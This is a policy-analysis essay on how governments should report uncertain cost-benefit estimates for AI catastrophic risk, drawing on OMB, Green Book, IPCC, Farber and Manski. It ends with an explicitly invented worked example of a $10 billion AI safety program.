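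| Catastrophic events | General advice on uncertainty | Break-even analysis of the change in probability, and possibly effects on future generations |
| Attitude to risk | Assume people are risk neutral, or explain why not | Take risk aversion into account where it matters |
| People outside the United States | Report effects on them separately | Include them in the main analysis in some cases |

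The older version is stricter about distributions. In a memo on the 2003 text, OMB listed formal probability analysis for billion-dollar rules among the main changes and warned that it could return a rule to an agency whose analysis fell short. Any serious attempt to regulate frontier AI would probably cross the billion-dollar threshold, so the agency would have to supply a distribution even though the probability of catastrophe is the input it knows least about.

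The 2003 version offers less help on catastrophes than OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023). Farber complains that the 2003 version tells agencies to present scenarios without explaining how to build them or what to do with the results. In the 2023 version, OMB told analysts not to leave out an effect merely because its size is highly uncertain, though it urged care with very speculative effects. It also suggested break-even analysis for when an agency can estimate the cost of a catastrophe but not how far a rule would lower its probability. While OMB was drafting that version, LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, asked it to make clear that "important" and "likely" effects include catastrophic threats of very low likelihood.

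OMB also gave an example of how to report a break-even analysis when two inputs are unknown. A pollution rule costs $200 million a year and prevents deaths worth $190 million. It also prevents some of the 200,000 days of illness that the pollution causes each year, but nobody knows how many, or what a day is worth. The rule breaks even if it prevents all of them and each is worth $50, or half of them at $100, or a tenth at $500. The agency can show these combinations in a table and let readers judge whether the actual benefits are likely to be higher or lower.

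The change in the advice on risk aversion matters most for catastrophes. The 2023 version includes a formula for converting an uncertain loss of income into the certain loss that people would find equally bad. With its default setting, a 1% chance of losing half one's income counts for 1.6 times the expected loss, and a 1% chance of losing 99% of it counts for about 12 times the expected loss. If the possible loss is 100%, the formula implies that people would give up all their income to avoid the 1% chance, which is the problem that Weitzman's critics found in the dismal theorem. An analyst who uses such a formula therefore has to report the worst loss it covers.

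OMB also warned against false precision, because an estimate usually can't be more precise than its most uncertain component. Cordes, a peer reviewer, called the 1.7% discount rate in OMB's own 2023 draft falsely precise, and the final version used 2%. Using 1.7% instead of 2% raises the present value of a benefit ten years away by only 3%, but it raises the present value of a benefit a century away by about a third.

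### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

The British government's manual, the Treasury's Green Book, recommends much the same tools, including break-even values, which it calls switching values. It also instructs officials to adjust for optimism, since project teams tend to understate costs and overstate benefits. No one has the record of past AI safety programs needed to calculate such an adjustment.

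The Green Book's discount rate also contains an estimate of catastrophic risk that few readers would notice. Cordes notes that Britain's 3.5% rate combines 2% for economic growth with 1.5% for time preference. In the 2022 edition, the Treasury split that 1.5% into 0.5% for impatience and 1% for the chance that a disaster or upheaval wipes out a policy's benefits. A 1% yearly chance is almost 10% over a decade. An analyst could thus report a 0.1% risk of AI catastrophe over that decade but discount the benefits as if the risk of disaster were about a hundred times greater. Analysts should state the risk of disaster that their discount rate already includes.

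The IPCC's climate reports use two sets of terms for uncertainty. The first describes how probable an outcome is. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very unlikely" at most 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. The second runs from very low to very high confidence and describes how good the evidence is and how far experts agree about it. Authors can therefore call an outcome improbable on strong evidence, or call a result poorly understood without implying that it is improbable. In passages that Farber quotes, the IPCC calls warming above its main range "extremely unlikely" but has high confidence in what such warming would do to the climate. It has only low confidence that the economic damage could exceed earlier estimates.

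AI risk reports could use the confidence scale almost unchanged. Adding "low confidence" to "a 1% risk" lets an official know that the next study may well change the figure. The likelihood words are less suitable. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI and a one-in-a-billion chance both count as "exceptionally unlikely", yet the expected losses differ by a factor of almost four million. When the possible losses are this large, analysts should always give the number, with or without the word.

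### Farber's rule and the case for reasons beside the numbers

Farber has drafted a disclosure rule for outcomes whose likelihood nobody can quantify with confidence, which Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* prints in full. The agency would have to provide:

1. a statement that it can't quantify the likelihood with reasonable confidence
2. an explanation of why the outcome matters to the decision
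3. a summary of the credible scientific evidence
4. its own evaluation, using methods that scientists generally accept

For an AI safety program, the third item would include the expert surveys, scenario models and tests of current systems, and the fourth might be a break-even calculation with results under several models. Farber adapted the wording from the federal guidelines for environmental impact statements because agencies and courts already know how to apply it.

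The rule covers unlikely catastrophes as long as they are "reasonably foreseeable". Credible scientific evidence has to support the analysis, which can't rest on "pure conjecture". An agency could try to avoid discussing AI takeover by calling it conjecture, since no takeover has happened and the surveys record only opinion, but one that wanted to discuss it could point to thousands of researchers and a growing body of experiments. Courts would eventually decide how much evidence the rule requires.

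Farber wants agencies to at least describe alternative scenarios and explain why they chose them. Farber also suggests that agencies standardize their scenarios where they can. Climate researchers already share a set of assumptions about population, growth and international cooperation, so readers can compare studies that use them. AI analysts have nothing equivalent, although the Forecasting Research Institute's slow and rapid scenarios for 2030 could be a start.

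Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, rejects the idea behind Farber's first item. Like Katja Grace, who leads the survey of AI researchers, Phillips-Robins argues that every policy choice implies some estimate of the probability. Phillips-Robins therefore calls deep uncertainty incoherent as a concept for policymakers and recommends that agencies begin with an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, however uncertain. Although the argument shows that a choice is consistent with certain probabilities, the official who made it may not have good evidence for them, and Farber wants that lack of evidence on the record. A report can satisfy both authors by giving a number and stating how little evidence supports it.

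Phillips-Robins also wants agencies to always supplement the numbers with a plausible argument in words for why the program would work. One reason is that heavy tails make the result depend on where the analyst cuts them off. The other is that a tiny probability of an enormous loss can outweigh everything else. If the analyst values survival highly enough, a program with a very small and poorly known chance of preventing extinction would rank above one that almost certainly saves thousands of people from air pollution.

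The essay gives a statistical reason to distrust very large claims. Suppose that government programs typically return $1 per dollar, with a standard deviation of $1, and that an analyst's estimate for a new program has a standard error as large as the estimate itself. If both follow normal distributions, a reader should expect about $1.20 from a program claimed to return $2, $1.09 from one claimed to return $10, and only $1.01 from one claimed to return $100, because the standard error grows with the estimate. This result depends on the normal distribution for past programs. If a few programs return a hundred times their cost, as vaccination campaigns sometimes have, a reader should discount large claims much less.

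A written argument helps most where the data are weakest, which for AI safety research is the link between spending and risk. "The program lowers the risk by 1%" gives a reader nothing to check, but a critic can investigate both claims in "the program pays for tests that could detect hidden goals before release, and companies have agreed to act on them." A detailed argument can also make a weak estimate look stronger, because people find detailed stories persuasive. Phillips-Robins accepts that such biases affect intuition as much as they affect numbers.

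### Incredible certitude

The economist Charles Manski has argued at length against reporting policy predictions as single figures. His paper *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011) discusses the Congressional Budget Office's 2010 forecast that President Obama's health care law would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The office gave no range, although the result depended on how millions of people, employers and insurers would respond.

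Manski's principle is that a conclusion becomes less credible as its assumptions become stronger. An analyst can always get an exact answer by assuming enough. Jones gets 15.8% of GDP by assuming a particular curve for how much safety spending reduces risk. Assuming only that spending might remove anywhere from none to most of the risk gives a range that starts at zero, which is less useful but much easier to defend. Manski would have analysts report both the exact answer and the range, so that readers can see how much the answer depends on the assumption.

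He also describes "dueling certitudes", in which two studies give exact but incompatible answers. In the 1990s, one research group found that treating cocaine users reduced consumption far more cheaply than intercepting the drug abroad, while another found that interception compared well. A National Research Council committee chaired by Manski concluded that neither study was a sound basis for policy. Estimates of AI risk from the concerned and skeptical camps can be treated the same way, since an official can find a precise number to support either side.

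Analysts often worry that readers will trust them less if they report ranges. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments on this question, one of them run on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. Participants saw a figure on a subject such as unemployment or migration, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement in words that it was uncertain. People who were shown the uncertainty noticed it, but they trusted the figure and its source only slightly less, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words.

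This is encouraging for ordinary statistics, but the experiments dealt with facts about the past and present, whereas the AI figures are forecasts whose high and low values can differ by a factor of a hundred. A review by Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice, also from 2020, found that error ranges and similar technical uncertainty usually didn't harm an audience's trust, but disagreement among experts often did. Uncertainty about AI catastrophe is mostly disagreement among experts, and hiding it would protect trust only until readers came across experts who disagreed with the reported estimate.

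### Why officials ask for one number

Manski repeats a story, which may be invented, about an economist who gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range. Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." The request is reasonable, because a legislature has to vote for a particular sum and a budget office has to add hundreds of forecasts together. If an agency leaves a cell blank because the range is too wide, others will probably treat it as zero, as US officials did with carbon emissions until a court objected.

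Wide ranges also let people choose the answer they want. If a report puts the net benefit of a safety program between a loss of $139 billion and a gain of $119 billion, opponents and supporters can each accurately quote the end that suits them, without having learned anything from the analysis. An agency could use such a range to defend any budget in court.

Analysts can answer both objections by reporting one main result, explaining clearly how they reached it, and then listing the changes that would reverse it. For an expected-loss calculation, the main result should be the mean. Analysts should choose the inputs and their weights before seeing the result, so that nobody can adjust them to get the preferred sign. OMB's 2023 advice supports reporting what would reverse the result. It recommends looking for "switch points", the values at which net benefits change sign, and it considers a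 worst case of limited use by itself because it doesn't show how likely that case is.

Estimates should show the effect of value judgments on separate lines. Cordes objected to OMB's proposal to give more weight to benefits for poorer people because the weighted total would mix a finding about efficiency with a judgment about fairness. He wanted agencies to show the unweighted result first. The same order would suit AI risk, with the result for people now alive first and the result that adds future generations or the rest of the world second. An official who doesn't share the analyst's view of how to value future people could still use the first figure.

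### How AI companies and regulators state the risk

AI developers mostly report capability thresholds and rarely report the probability of a catastrophe. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 is typical. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and then lists abilities that would create a risk of such harm, such as helping novices make known biological weapons. If a model has one of these abilities, OpenAI must add safeguards. The framework doesn't give the probability of severe harm with or without them.

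System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, follow the same pattern. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In one of its trials, people with access to the model scored about 2.5 times as high on plans for acquiring a biological weapon as people with only the internet. This effect was measured against a control group, unlike most inputs to a cost-benefit analysis. But estimating expected deaths would also require the number of people who try to acquire such a weapon and their chance of completing the physical steps.

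The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes somewhat further. Companies that sign it agree to estimate both the probability and the severity of each systemic risk. They may use a word such as "moderate", a matrix that combines "unlikely" with "high impact", or percentages and sums in euros, so a company can comply without giving any numerical probability. Signatories also agree to state the conditions under which their argument that a risk is acceptable would no longer hold, which is close to giving a break-even value.

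The advantage of capability thresholds is that a company can test whether a model has a given capability, whereas nobody can test whether the risk of extinction is 1%. But thresholds are a poor basis for a budget, because a model just above a threshold gets the same label as one far above it. The AI Futures Project's monthly ceiling would be a true probability limit, but it is only a proposal.

US law doesn't give a usable definition of the event either. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, quotes a 2022 act of Congress that defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, which is clear enough. But the act's "global catastrophic risk" covers events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization". Two forecasters could easily disagree about whether such an event had happened, so a report needs to specify a death toll and a date.

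### A worked example

Suppose that the US government is considering a $10 billion program of AI safety research and testing. The risk estimates and the program's effects below are invented, but the value of a life is the one HHS uses in 2026. A full report of the main result would look like this:

| Item | What the report states |
|---|---|
| Event and period | AI causes the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, starting between 2027 and 2036 |
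| Risk without the program | 0.1% or 1.9%, with equal weight; mean 1%. Source: two expert panels that disagree. Low confidence |
| Effect of the program | 30% chance that it cuts the risk by 1% of its size, 60% that it does nothing, 10% that it raises the risk by 1% of its size; mean cut 0.2%. Source: staff judgment, no data. Very low confidence |
| Value of each death prevented | $14.1 million; range $6.6–21.5 million. Source: HHS |
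| Tail and cap | Nine in ten such events kill 10% of Americans and one in ten kills all of them. The loss can't exceed 340 million deaths |
| Discounting | 3% a year, with all costs now and all deaths in ten years |
| Dependence between inputs | None assumed between the risk and the program's effect |
| Mean result | Benefit of $14 billion, net benefit of $4 billion |
| Range | From −$139 billion to +$119 billion; 15% chance that the program is worth its cost |
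| Break-even risk | 0.74% over the ten years, if the program's mean effect is right |
| Left out | Deaths abroad, future generations, smaller disasters and unimagined pathways, which would probably raise the benefit; any delay to useful AI, which would lower it |

The average event kills 19% of Americans, or 64.6 million people. Valuing each death at $14.1 million and discounting for ten years gives a loss of about $678 trillion. The program lowers the probability by 0.2% of 1%, or one chance in 50,000, so its expected benefit is $13.6 billion. Without discounting, it prevents about 1,300 American deaths on average. The extremes of the range both assume a 1.9% risk, with the program working in one case and backfiring in the other.

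The mean result is positive, but it doesn't survive most changes to the model:

| Change to the model | Net benefit |
|---|---|
| Only the skeptical panel is right (0.1% risk) | −$9 billion |
| Only the concerned panel is right (1.9% risk) | +$16 billion |
| The program is half as likely to work when the risk is high (20%, against 40% when it is low) | −$3 billion |
| No event kills more than 10% of people | −$3 billion |
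| The discount rate is 7% | −$1 billion |
| The value of a life is at the low or high end of the HHS range | −$4 billion or +$11 billion |
| Safety research achieves nothing until spending reaches $50 billion | −$10 billion |

The third row keeps the average risk and the average effect the same and changes only the link between them, which turns a gain into a loss. A reader who saw only the means and ranges of the separate inputs could not discover this. The last row changes the form of the model instead of an input.

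An official can now see which disagreements matter. Research into whether the program works better or worse in dangerous conditions could change the decision, as could a better estimate of how often a catastrophe would lead to extinction. The choice between a 3% and a 7% discount rate also determines whether the estimated net benefit is positive or negative, which is awkward because the 2003 guidance asks for both rates.

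It would be misleading to report the same analysis as "The AI safety program will produce a net benefit of $3.56 billion." The arithmetic is correct, but the sentence gives three significant digits for a figure that rests partly on staff judgment, and it omits that the skeptical panel's estimate would turn the gain into a loss. Opponents could use the same table to report only that the program has an 85% chance of not being worth its cost, which would be equally misleading because the whole case for the program rests on the other 15%.
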